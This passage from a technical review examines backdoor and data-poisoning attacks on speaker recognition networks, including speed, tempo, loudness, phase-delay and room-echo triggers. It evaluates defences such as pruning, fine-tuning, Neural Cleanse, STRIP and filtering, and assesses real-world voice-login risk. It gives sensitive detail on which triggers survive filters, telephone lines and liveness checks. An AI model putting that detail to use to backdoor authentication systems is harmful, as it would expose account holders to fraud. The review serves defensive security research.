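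Activation clustering, which *MASTERKEY* mentions as a way to separate clean from poisoned samples, uses the network's internal features. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and checks whether the features of recordings labelled as one speaker form two distinct groups. In RawNet3, slowed recordings of different people formed a single group. The method would expose these recordings only if the target's genuine recordings lay outside that group, and Ye and colleagues did not test the method.

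If the developer uses a public dataset, comparing each file's cryptographic hash with the publisher's list would reveal any change made after publication, whatever the trigger and whether or not the labels are correct. This can't help if the attacker altered the recordings before publication, or if no trusted list exists.

### Pruning the network

Pruning switches off some of a network's neurons, its computing units. In the usual version, the defender assumes that certain neurons respond to the trigger but are inactive during ordinary speech. The defender therefore runs clean recordings through the network and removes the least active neurons.

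Xiong and colleagues pruned ECAPA-TDNN models containing the GDBACK backdoor. The attack's success rate fell only slightly while clean accuracy stayed near its original level, and stronger pruning noticeably reduced both. Cai and colleagues found that pruning reduced success rate and clean accuracy by nearly equal amounts for both of their attacks. They think this is because their triggers extend over the whole recording, so that the backdoor and normal recognition are not confined to separate neurons.

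Ye and colleagues pruned neurons at random from the last fully connected layer of RawNet3. Removing up to 40 per cent of them hardly affected the speed and tempo attacks, and removing many more also damaged clean accuracy. This is a weak test of pruning, because random selection is as likely to remove a neuron that responds to the voice as one that responds to the trigger. Random pruning would tend to reduce all the speakers' scores by a similar proportion and so leave the same speaker with the highest score.

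Pruning has worked best against the emotional-speech attack. Schoof and colleagues found that pruning only the final convolutional layer sometimes had little effect, so they extended it to earlier layers. Removing a small share of neurons from many layers reduced the success of the "surprise" trigger by around 40 per cent and left clean accuracy almost intact. The "neutral" trigger was harder to remove.

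The attack would still have worked about half the time, whether they mean 40 per cent of the original rate or 40 percentage points. But they tested only the pruning half of the original method, which then retrains the network on clean data to restore lost accuracy. With retraining, they might have been able to prune more. Their result also suggests that testing only the last layer can underestimate what pruning can do.

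### Retraining on clean data

Fine-tuning a backdoored model means training it further on clean recordings, in the hope that it will stop responding to the trigger. Cai and colleagues used 10 per cent of the clean training data. The success rates of both attacks fell as fine-tuning went on but stayed above 55 per cent. Fine-tuning had even less effect when Xiong and colleagues used 5 per cent of the data and trained ECAPA-TDNN for 50 passes. The attack's success rate fell only slightly on LibriSpeech and barely changed on VoxCeleb1, although clean accuracy on VoxCeleb1 improved, which shows that the training was changing the model.

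Training a backdoored network on clean recordings may leave the backdoor in place, because those recordings do not contain the trigger and so produce no errors that would push the network to stop responding to it. If the backdoor also relies on features that the network needs for recognising voices, nothing in clean training would remove those features, and pruning can't remove them without making recognition worse.

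Krčo and colleagues provide a useful comparison because their trigger, one person's natural voice, can occur in clean data. They fine-tuned two speech-to-text models, each with backdoors for two different voices. For each voice, the table gives the share of the trigger speaker's recordings that activated the backdoor.

| Clean data used for fine-tuning | Whisper-medium (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (%) |
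|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 / 66.4 | 41.8 / 50.9 |
| VoxPopuli | 2.3 / 0.0 | 19.2 / 45.7 |
| VoxCeleb without the trigger speaker | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.8 / 30.2 |
| VoxCeleb with the trigger speaker | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

When the clean data included correctly transcribed recordings of the trigger speaker, the backdoor disappeared from both models. That fits the explanation above, since each such recording contradicts what the attacker trained the model to do. But Whisper lost its backdoors even without such recordings, so the type of model or its training must also matter.

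The table suggests that speaker recognition models could be defended by fine-tuning them on correctly labelled recordings altered in many ways. Slowed copies would train the model not to treat slowed speech as a trigger, just as speed perturbation with unchanged labels would. The defence would work only if at least one of the alterations was close enough to the trigger. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues tested it against their attacks.

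### Searching for the trigger with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method originally designed for images, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. For each speaker $y$, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign everyone's recordings to that speaker. In its standard form, it minimises

$$\sum_x L\big(F_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

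Here $x$ is the input, $\Delta$ is the pattern and $m$ is a mask that controls where the pattern replaces the input. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. If $s_y=\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the size of the mask for speaker $y$, the anomaly index is

$$A_y=\frac{|s_y-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{MAD}(s)},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An unusually small mask with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, because it means that a tiny change is enough to turn everyone into that speaker.

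Xiong and colleagues found that GDBACK's target had an index of 1.71. Several innocent speakers had similar or higher values, so lowering the threshold would not have helped much. If the mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 4.4 per cent of innocent speakers would have masks small enough to reach that index, giving about 11 false alarms in a list of 251 speakers.

Neural Cleanse assumes that a fixed pattern can stand in for the trigger. A steady tone meets this assumption, and a click should too if the network responds to it wherever it occurs in the recording. GDBACK delays the sound already in the recording, so its effect is different each time and no single pattern can reproduce it. Speed changes break the assumption for the same reason. Xiong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse only on GDBACK, so their test does not show whether it would have detected PhaseBack's fixed phase pattern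 in the same networks.

### Filtering the incoming recording

Filters assume that the trigger occupies a part of the sound that the network can do without. They work well against ultrasound, which disappears when a system converts its input to 16 kHz. Speed Master, by contrast, affects every part of the recording. Ye and colleagues tried four kinds of processing:

- Mean filtering smooths the waveform by averaging neighbouring samples.
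- Low-pass filtering removes high frequencies.
- High-pass filtering removes low frequencies.
- Noise reduction turns down frequency bands where the sound is weak enough to be background noise.

The table gives clean accuracy first and attack success second.

| Processing | Speed trigger (%) | Tempo trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 90.72 / 99.27 | 91.07 / 99.17 |
| Low-pass filter | 66.82 / 99.14 | 80.94 / 99.02 |
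| High-pass filter | 85.15 / 99.09 | 82.76 / 99.02 |
| Noise reduction | 90.29 / 99.15 | 90.68 / 99.26 |

None of these operations restores the original speed, so their failure is unsurprising. The low-pass filter harmed honest users far more than the attacker.

Xiong and colleagues tested GDBACK on LibriSpeech against two filters that remove high frequencies and two that disturb phase. Each column lists ECAPA-TDNN, x-vector and RawNet3, in that order.

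| Processing | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.89 / 99.56 / 99.33 | 99.70 / 98.71 / 94.89 |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 10.32 / 9.98 / 55.60 | 91.81 / 78.40 / 96.72 |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | 13.59 / 13.39 / 94.13 | 98.92 / 96.82 / 98.21 |
| Phase jitter | 98.85 / 99.56 / 99.22 | 99.66 / 98.65 / 94.85 |
| Random all-pass filter | 98.92 / 99.56 / 98.31 | 99.66 / 98.75 / 93.40 |

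GDBACK still succeeded 98.92 per cent of the time against ECAPA-TDNN after low-pass filtering, which is puzzling. The network seemed to respond to GDBACK's 12-millisecond delay at 4 kHz, but the filter removes most of the sound there, and the delay that remains below 3.4 kHz is at most 2 milliseconds.

One possible explanation is that the network labelled many filtered recordings as the target, with or without the trigger. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Clean accuracy was only 13.59 per cent, so the network could have labelled up to 86 per cent of the untriggered recordings as the target. The trigger might then account for as little as 12 or 13 percentage points of the success rate.

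The RawNet3 result is much stronger evidence that the backdoor survives. The model still correctly identified 94.13 per cent of the filtered clean recordings, so it can't have assigned more than about 6 per cent of them to the target. At least 92 points of its 98.21 per cent success rate must come from the trigger. RawNet3 may respond to the smaller delays at lower frequencies, or to traces of sound above 3.4 kHz if the filter cuts off gradually.

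The same reasoning supports the Speed Master results. Even with the low-pass filter, the model backdoored with the speed trigger identified two thirds of clean recordings correctly, so at least 66 percentage points of the attack's success came from the trigger.

These tests apparently filtered only the test recordings. A company that planned to filter all incoming speech would normally train on filtered speech as well, which should recover much of the lost accuracy. Filtering the training data would also remove most of the sound near 4 kHz from the poisoned recordings, leaving less of GDBACK's trigger for the network to learn. Xiong and colleagues do not report testing this.

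Phase jitter and the random all-pass filter left clean accuracy intact but hardly affected the attack. Xiong and colleagues do not state how strongly either one changed the recordings. A weak filter would leave most of GDBACK's delay in place, so the results do not rule out that a stronger one would work.

Schoof and colleagues tested three other kinds of processing against emotional triggers:

- Quantisation rounds the samples to coarser values.
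- Median filtering replaces each sample with the middle value of its neighbours.
- "Squeezing" reduces the sampling rate and then raises it again.

None of the defences reduced the attack's success much without also harming clean accuracy. With "sad" as the trigger, stronger quantisation reduced clean accuracy, but the attack's success rate stayed high.

The paper's squeezing test may not have removed anything. Its formula for halving the sampling rate keeps every second sample and replaces the others with zeros. The result contains the whole original recording at half strength, plus a copy with its frequencies reversed, so a sound at 1 kHz also appears at 7 kHz. This adds distortion without removing the high frequencies. If the software followed the formula, the test provides little evidence about ordinary resampling.

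Cai and colleagues did not test any filters or automatic volume levelling, which turns up quiet passages and turns down loud ones. Levelling is an obvious candidate defence against ASMA because it directly reduces the rise and fall in loudness.

### Mixing recordings and removing everything except speech

STRIP mixes an incoming recording with many clean ones and runs each mixture through the model. It assumes that a trigger will survive the mixing and keep pointing to the target, whereas an ordinary recording will produce a variety of names. The measure of variety is the entropy,

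$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of mixtures that the model assigns to speaker $i$. If the model names the target for all of them, the entropy is zero. If it divides them equally among ten people, the entropy is 3.3. (Some versions use the model's probabilities instead of its final answers.)

Ye and colleagues mixed 100 recordings into 300 others and could not distinguish the entropies of triggered and clean speech. Cai and colleagues got the same result for both of their attacks. Schoof and colleagues used a version of this method adapted to audio and found no practical threshold that separated triggered from clean recordings, although it worked slightly better on the "sad" trigger than on the "neutral" one.

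Schoof and colleagues suggest that STRIP is better suited to fixed triggers. A tone remains a spike at one frequency even after the software adds another voice, but an emotional tone of voice can get lost in the mixture. The same is true of loudness changes. Adding unrelated speech at the original level fills in ASMA's quiet moments and reduces the gap between its loudest and quietest points from 16.5 to about

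$$10\log_{10}\frac{2.0^2+1}{0.3^2+1}\approx 6.6\ \text{decibels},$$

which is well below the mildest change that Cai and colleagues tested. A mixture of slowed and normal speech likewise contains two voices at different speeds, and only one of them has the trigger.

Voice activity detection removes the parts of a recording that contain no speech. Using it as a defence assumes that the trigger lies outside the speech or does not resemble it. Krčo and colleagues report that Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, used it to counter environmental sounds as triggers in the Whisper speech recognition model. It should also trim the silence that PaddingBack adds to the end of a recording. But a click in the middle of a word would probably survive, and a change of speed, loudness or delay remains in the speech that the software keeps. However, removing pauses weakened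 the tempo trigger in one of the three audio language models that Lin and colleagues tested, though not much in the other two.

A defence can also look better than it is when it is tested against an attacker who has not prepared for it. Krčo and colleagues used voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker, to reduce the success rate of their voice-triggered backdoors to between 0 and 12.9 per cent. When the attacker's training took this defence into account, the success rate rose to between 52.6 and 99.1 per cent. Speaker recognition can't use anonymisation, since it removes the identity that the system needs, but tests of other defences would be more informative if they included a prepared attacker.

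### Cropping, shifting and changing the speed as a test

Because triggers differ in timing, a defender could also crop, shift or re-time a recording and check whether the model's answer stays the same. *STEP* takes a related approach, since its full title describes "stability-based trigger exposure profiling" for audio backdoors. What such a test could reveal depends on how much of the recording the trigger fills.

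Cropping should work best against short sounds. Suppose an attacker adds a 0.22-second click to an 8-second recording, and the defender runs the model separately on three windows: 0 to 3 seconds, 2.5 to 5.5 seconds and 5 to 8 seconds. Wherever the click falls, at least one window will contain all of it and at least one will contain none of it. If the click triggers the backdoor reliably, the model will output the target for one window and the true speaker for another.

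The test raises false alarms because short windows also make ordinary recognition less accurate. If recognition in each window were as accurate as Xiong and colleagues' clean ECAPA-TDNN models are on 3-second segments, and errors in different windows were independent, all three answers would be correct for 95 per cent of LibriSpeech recordings but only 42 per cent of VoxCeleb1 recordings. Errors within one recording are probably related, so the real figures could be higher, but the test would still work better with a good model and clear speech.

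Cropping can't expose a trigger that fills the recording. Every piece of a slowed recording is also slow, so the model should identify the target speaker each time, and this stable result would wrongly suggest that the recording is clean. Shifting the audio also failed against GDBACK, which still worked after the 80-millisecond shift that Xiong and colleagues tried. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.9 to 98.5 per cent.

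If a trigger slows a recording to 0.8 times its original speed, playing the recording 1.25 times as fast would undo it, and the model should then identify the true speaker. But speeding up an honest user's recording by the same amount would raise its pitch by almost four semitones, which could also change the model's answer. A 5 per cent change would be safer for honest users but might leave the trigger strong enough to work.

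A defender could avoid this problem by testing the model before use, playing clean recordings of known speakers at a range of speeds and counting how often the model outputs each name. Even a clean model would probably make many errors at extreme speeds, and those errors might go mostly to people with naturally low or high voices. But a model with the Speed Master backdoor should output a single name for about 99 per cent of the recordings at the trigger speed. Running the same test on an independently trained clean model would show whether such a concentration is abnormal. Ye and colleagues did not run this test.

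The same approach could work for GDBACK. Xiong and colleagues suggest that future defences look for unusual group delays and test how a model responds when the defender compensates for them, but they did not build such a defence. A defender could instead try a series of all-pass filters on clean recordings. About thirty filters with GDBACK's standard settings, centred 250 Hz apart, would cover the range up to 8 kHz. One of them would be within 125 Hz of the attacker's frequency and delay sound there by almost 10 milliseconds, which should activate the backdoor in ECAPA-TDNN more than nine times in ten. This prediction is based on one network and one dataset, and the defender would first have to suspect that the trigger was a delay.

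## What the attacks mean for voice authentication in use

To break into a stranger's bank account, an attacker must evade the defences and also get poisoned recordings or a poisoned model into the system the bank uses. The trigger must then still work after passing through a room, a microphone and perhaps a telephone line. Finally, the network must mistake the triggered recording for the account holder's voice. Researchers have tested triggers in rooms several times but hardly ever over the telephone. They have mostly assumed access to the training data without showing how an attacker would get it.

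### Playing the trigger in a room

When an attacker plays a trigger over the air, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone change the sound before the network receives it. The table compares the main tests. Its last row comes from *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which used a room's echoes as the trigger.

| Trigger | Test | Success over the air (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised everyday sound (Shi and colleagues) | average over spoken commands and speaker recognition | above 99 |
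| Hidden frequency trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | speaker recognition and hotwords | above 81 |
| Slower tempo (Ye and colleagues) | 100 recordings in a conference room, two networks | 90 |
| FSMA and ASMA (Cai and colleagues) | indoor room, average of four networks | 83 and 81 |
| GDBACK (Xiong and colleagues) | 200 recordings for each of three networks, 1 metre away | 96.5, 99 and 78 |
| Room echoes (Chen and colleagues) | five rooms, three networks | 97.4 to 100 |

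These figures can't be used to rank the triggers, because the researchers prepared the triggers differently. Shi and colleagues optimised their sound for playback jointly with the network, which, as *MASTERKEY* points out, assumes complete access to the model. Ye and colleagues added room echoes and noise during training. An attacker who can only alter data could also add these to the poisoned recordings. Ye and colleagues tested only the tempo version of their attack. With 100 recordings, a result of 90 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 83 to 94 per cent.

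Xiong and colleagues played triggered speech from a smartphone and recorded it on a computer in an ordinary room. ECAPA-TDNN assigned 100 per cent of the original files and 96.5 per cent of the new recordings to the target. For the x-vector network, the rate rose from 98.5 to 99 per cent, a difference of one recording. For RawNet3, it fell from 96 to 78 per cent. RawNet3 takes the waveform as input, so it may depend on fine details of phase that the room disturbs, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

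The loudness attacks lost about 15 percentage points compared with the digital tests. Cai and colleagues attribute the loss to physical effects such as signal attenuation. However, making the whole recording quieter would not change its rhythm, and echoes should not flatten a slow rhythm much either. If the echoes in a room take $R$ seconds to fade by 60 decibels (the reverberation time), a regular swing in energy at $F$ cycles per second keeps about this share of its depth:

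$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi F R/13.8)^2}}$$

With a reverberation time of half a second, a 1 Hz swing keeps 98 per cent of its depth and a 4 Hz swing keeps 74 per cent. For ASMA, other causes seem more likely, such as background noise filling in the quiet moments or a recorder that adjusts its own volume.

Whether an ultrasonic trigger works depends heavily on the equipment. Koffas and colleagues activated a backdoor in an Android app by playing an inaudible tone over the air. When Chen and colleagues reproduced the attack, its success rate fell sharply over the air, partly because most speaker recognition systems use only frequencies below 8 kHz. Zhang and colleagues instead hid their trigger by keeping its energy below 45 per cent of the background noise's energy. Their attack also had a much lower success rate over the air than when software inserted the trigger.

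### Whether the trigger or the room caused the error

Echoes and noise, like filters, can make a network wrongly identify a speaker as the target, so a high success rate in a noisy room should be compared with results for untriggered speech. Xiong and colleagues do not report this comparison for their playback test, but they do report ECAPA-TDNN's clean accuracy with simulated echoes and noise.

The last column of the table shows the minimum share of the success rate that is due to the trigger. This minimum is for the worst case, in which the network classifies the speaker as the target every time it misidentifies a recording without the trigger. The noise, speech and music are 5 decibels quieter than the speaker's voice.

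| Condition | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Minimum due to the trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99 |
| Reverberation time 0.2 s | 83.2 | 96.2 | 79 |
| Reverberation time 0.5 s | 55.3 | 89.6 | 45 |
| Reverberation time 0.8 s | 40.2 | 82.0 | 22 |
| Background noise | 45.8 | 98.2 | 44 |
| Other people's speech | 49.2 | 88.2 | 37 |
| Music | 28.7 | 97.0 | 26 |

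The trigger still has a clear effect in every condition, and its real share is probably well above these minimums. But no company would install a system that misidentifies almost half of its users in a room with a reverberation time of half a second. A company would train the network on speech with echoes and noise, and Xiong and colleagues do not report how GDBACK performs on a network trained that way.

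### Using a room's echoes as the trigger

A room's impulse response, $h$, is what a microphone would record after a single, extremely short click. It describes how strong each echo is and when it arrives. Speech $x$ reaches the microphone as

$$y[n]=\sum_k h[k]\,x[n-k]+\text{noise},$$

so every echo adds a delayed and usually weaker copy of the speech. Chen and colleagues trained networks to treat one room's echoes as a trigger. The attacker then needs no loudspeaker at all, and can activate the backdoor by talking in that room.

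In a first experiment, researchers measured the impulse response of a meeting room by playing a rising tone. They applied this response to 10 per cent of the training recordings and relabelled them as the target. When they played test recordings in the same room, the attack succeeded about 98 per cent of the time.

A real attacker would attract attention by playing test tones in somebody else's office, so the full attack estimates the echoes from the room's size, its wall materials and the positions of the attacker and the device. The reverberation time comes from Eyring's formula,

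$$R=\frac{24\ln(10)\,V}{-c\,S\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

where $V$ is the room's volume, $S$ is its surface area, $c$ is the speed of sound and $\alpha$ is the average share of sound that the surfaces absorb. The meeting room measured 6.0 by 5.5 by 2.6 metres. If its surfaces absorbed 20 per cent of the sound, the reverberation time would be 0.49 seconds, but at 30 per cent it would be only 0.31 seconds. A mistake about the carpet or ceiling could therefore change the estimate considerably.

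A generative network turns these measurements into many slightly different impulse responses, and each poisoned recording gets one. This variety makes the poisoning less noticeable and should also help the backdoor tolerate small errors in the estimate.

Honest users speak in the same room, so a backdoor triggered by the room's echoes alone would identify all of them as the target. Chen and colleagues avoid this by poisoning only the recordings of one source speaker, normally the attacker. They add the echoes of different rooms to other people's recordings and keep the labels correct. The network should then identify a speaker as the target only when it detects both the attacker's voice and the echoes of the chosen room.

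The experiments covered three networks on LibriSpeech, including DeepSpeaker, a speaker-embedding network. The table gives clean accuracy for both an unpoisoned network and a backdoored one, and all the results are averages over five rooms.

| Network | 100 speakers: clean accuracy (%) | 100 speakers: success (%) | 250 speakers: clean accuracy (%) | 250 speakers: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
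| x-vector | 92.95 / 94.49 | 97.41 | 93.98 / 95.34 | 100 |
| DeepSpeaker | 97.28 / 96.57 | 100 | 93.14 / 91.48 | 100 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 91.88 / 90.93 | 100 | 88.32 / 87.49 | 100 |

Because the poisoned data included the attacker's voice, the network could in principle have learnt to identify that person as the target in any room. A control test makes this unlikely, since the attack performed poorly when Chen and colleagues poisoned the data with echoes from random rooms. If the voice alone had been enough, the choice of room should not have mattered.

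The attack is harder to carry out than these success rates imply. Chen and colleagues write that it could work for any adversary, but the adversary's own voice has to be in the training data. One person out of 100 would normally provide about 1 per cent of the recordings, so reaching the default poisoning rate of 10 per cent would take many altered copies of that person's speech, or several source speakers. The researchers also poison the training data while the developer is adding artificial echoes to it, a step that an employee might control but an outsider would not.

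The accuracy figures may also overstate how well the system recognises ordinary users. Chen and colleagues placed the loudspeaker 1.5 metres from the microphone for triggered speech but only 0.2 metres away for ordinary speech, where echoes are much weaker relative to the voice. A harder test would check whether honest users are still identified correctly when they stand where the attacker would.

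Their comparison with earlier attacks included their own version of Shi's optimised sound, which succeeded over the air 35 to 98 per cent of the time across six networks, three of which recognised spoken commands. Shi and colleagues reported an average above 99 per cent. Researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival's attack than their own, but a gap this large suggests that success over the air depends a great deal on the set-up.

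### What a telephone line would remove

A traditional telephone call carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, while newer wideband calls reach about 7 kHz. The next table shows how a traditional call should affect each trigger, as predicted from the trigger's design rather than measured.

| Trigger | What it changes | After a traditional call |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 21 kHz | gone |
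| PhaseBack | about 30 to 160 Hz | mostly gone |
| StealthPhase | above about 3.3 kHz | almost entirely gone |
| GDBACK | mainly around 4 kHz | mostly gone, with delays of up to 2 ms left |
| Speed change | pitch, resonances and duration | mostly intact |
| Tempo change | duration | intact |
| ASMA | loudness | intact unless the phone evens out the volume |

Even a wideband call would remove ultrasound, but it would keep GDBACK's frequencies. A call would also remove the empty band that slowing a recording leaves at the top of the spectrum, but the change in pitch would survive. Even if the call removed a deep voice's lowest frequency, which falls below 300 Hz, the spacing of the higher harmonics would still carry the pitch.

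Calls also compress speech to save data. Compression methods are generally designed to keep what people notice, and people notice changes in speed much more than changes in phase. Compression is therefore probably more likely to damage phase triggers than speed triggers, but the amount of damage would depend on the method and connection quality.

For these triggers, the filtering tests come closest to telephone conditions, since the only telephone test was *MASTERKEY*'s, which used synthetic speech. Xiong and colleagues reduced the sampling rate of GDBACK's test recordings to 8 kHz, the usual rate for traditional calls. By the same worst-case calculation as before, the trigger accounted for at least 52 percentage points of the attack's success rate on RawNet3.

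The results for the other two networks are nearly impossible to interpret, because those networks misidentified about nine in ten clean recordings. The minimum is 2 points for ECAPA-TDNN and zero for the x-vector network.

A bank that takes calls would also need a network trained on telephone speech, and converting the training data to telephone format would damage some triggers before the network could learn them. An ultrasonic tone would disappear, leaving the attacker with only mislabelled recordings. A change of tempo would remain in both the training data and the call, so it is the strongest candidate among the timing triggers for a telephone attack. However, Ye and colleagues tested it only in files and in a conference room.

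### Getting into the training data

Like the earlier studies, both Chen and colleagues and Cai and colleagues justify their assumptions about access by noting that many developers rely on outside data and models to save money. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), who designed *MASTERKEY*, add that several popular speaker verification models, including ECAPA-TDNN, are open source.

These remarks make the route plausible, but they aren't surveys of what banks or their suppliers use. The success rates come from models that the researchers backdoored themselves, so they don't measure how often an attacker could get a backdoor into a commercial product.

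The danger comes from downloading trained weights or recordings, rather than from reusing a published design. Cai and colleagues describe the x-vector design as widely adopted in industry, but a company that builds an x-vector network and trains it on its own recordings gets no backdoor from anyone else's copy.

A supplier that combines a public dataset with its own data will also dilute the poison. Suppose an attacker has altered 0.6 per cent of a public dataset, and the supplier adds twice as many clean recordings as the dataset contains. The poisoning rate drops to 0.2 per cent, half the level at which the speed trigger began to work well on RawNet3. To keep the rate at 0.6 per cent, the attacker would have to poison 1.8 per cent of the public data. In VoxCeleb2, that would put about 20,000 extra recordings under one person's name, when the average speaker has about 185.

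Chen and colleagues list other possible attackers, including the system's provider and its employees. An employee could learn which data the company uses and which checks it runs, so this threat is more plausible than an outsider guessing what is in a private training set. But someone with that much access might not need a backdoor. Replacing a customer's stored voice sample could be easier, although it would affect only one account and might leave a record.

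### Checks for live speech

Many attacks on voice login use a recording, so a system can check whether a live person is speaking. In *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection*, Gaubitch and Looney, of the company Pindrop, describe one physical basis for such a check. Live speech picks up the echoes of one room. If someone records the speech in one room and plays it in another, it picks up the echoes of both:

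$$\text{live: } h_1*x,\qquad \text{replayed: } h_2*h_1*x.$$

Here $*$ stands for the sum over echoes given earlier.

This could help against several triggers in the over-the-air tests, because the slowed, pulsing and delayed recordings were all finished files played through a loudspeaker. Slowing a recording also stretches its echoes, so at a speed factor of 0.8, a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds becomes 0.5 seconds. The check would have less to measure if the original recording contained hardly any echoes, as with speech recorded very close to the microphone or generated by a computer.

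A click played while the attacker speaks is harder for a liveness check to detect, because the voice is live and carries the echoes of only one room. The room-echo attack is harder still to detect, since nothing comes from a loudspeaker. Chen and colleagues report that their attack can bypass liveness detection, which is unsurprising when the attacker is a live person talking normally. A liveness check can't establish whose voice it is, and the attacker has tampered with the network that should do so.

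Asking callers to repeat a new phrase has the same weakness. It stops an attacker who has only an old recording, but an attacker speaking live can repeat the phrase.

### Copying the victim's voice instead

Most attackers have simpler options than a backdoor. Guo and colleagues explain that in a replay attack, the attacker records the victim and plays the recording to the system. In a synthesis attack, the attacker uses clips of the victim's voice to generate new speech. Neither requires access to the training data, and voice-copying software such as FreeVC needs very little recorded speech.

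The backdoor has an advantage over voice cloning mainly when the attacker has no recordings of the victim. Fortier and colleagues' best verification results therefore matter less in practice, because they required such recordings. An attacker who had them could try to clone each victim's voice without touching the training data.

A universal trigger such as *MASTERKEY*'s avoids that problem on networks where it works, and can be used against many accounts. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the number of accounts and the chance of getting poisoned data into a working system.

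Suppose that finding recordings of one customer and cloning the voice takes three hours, while planting a universal backdoor takes 600 hours and using it takes five minutes per customer. If both methods always worked, the backdoor would save time after about 206 customers. If the trigger worked on only half of the customers, that number would rise only to 212. But if only one planting attempt in ten reached a system in use, the attacker would need more than 2,000 customers to justify the expected effort. In this example, access to the training data matters far more than whether the trigger is good or mediocre.

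A backdoor also makes more sense for an attacker when the system recognizes a fixed list of speakers. If a door opens for 50 employees whose recordings were used to train the network, the attacker can choose any of them as the target and doesn't need to resemble that person. The speed, loudness and delay experiments used a fixed list of this kind. A backdoor may make sense too against a system that is good at detecting copied voices, because an attacker who speaks live, with a click or a chosen room as the trigger, doesn't need a copied voice.

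### Using voice with other checks

If a bank login also requires a code from the customer's phone, an attacker whose voice trigger always works still has to obtain the code. This also protects against recordings and cloned voices, so the bank doesn't need to know which attack it is facing. The protection fails if passing the voice check is enough to change the other check, for example by registering a new phone or resetting the code. The attacker could then use the trigger once and receive every later code.

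Banks could also look for the same voice across accounts, which would not require knowing the trigger. If slowed recordings group together in login embeddings, as they did in RawNet3's features, someone who used the trigger on many accounts would appear as the same voice on all of them. Family members and people with similar voices would cause some false alarms, and an attacker who wanted only one account would leave no such pattern. Ye and colleagues did not test this.
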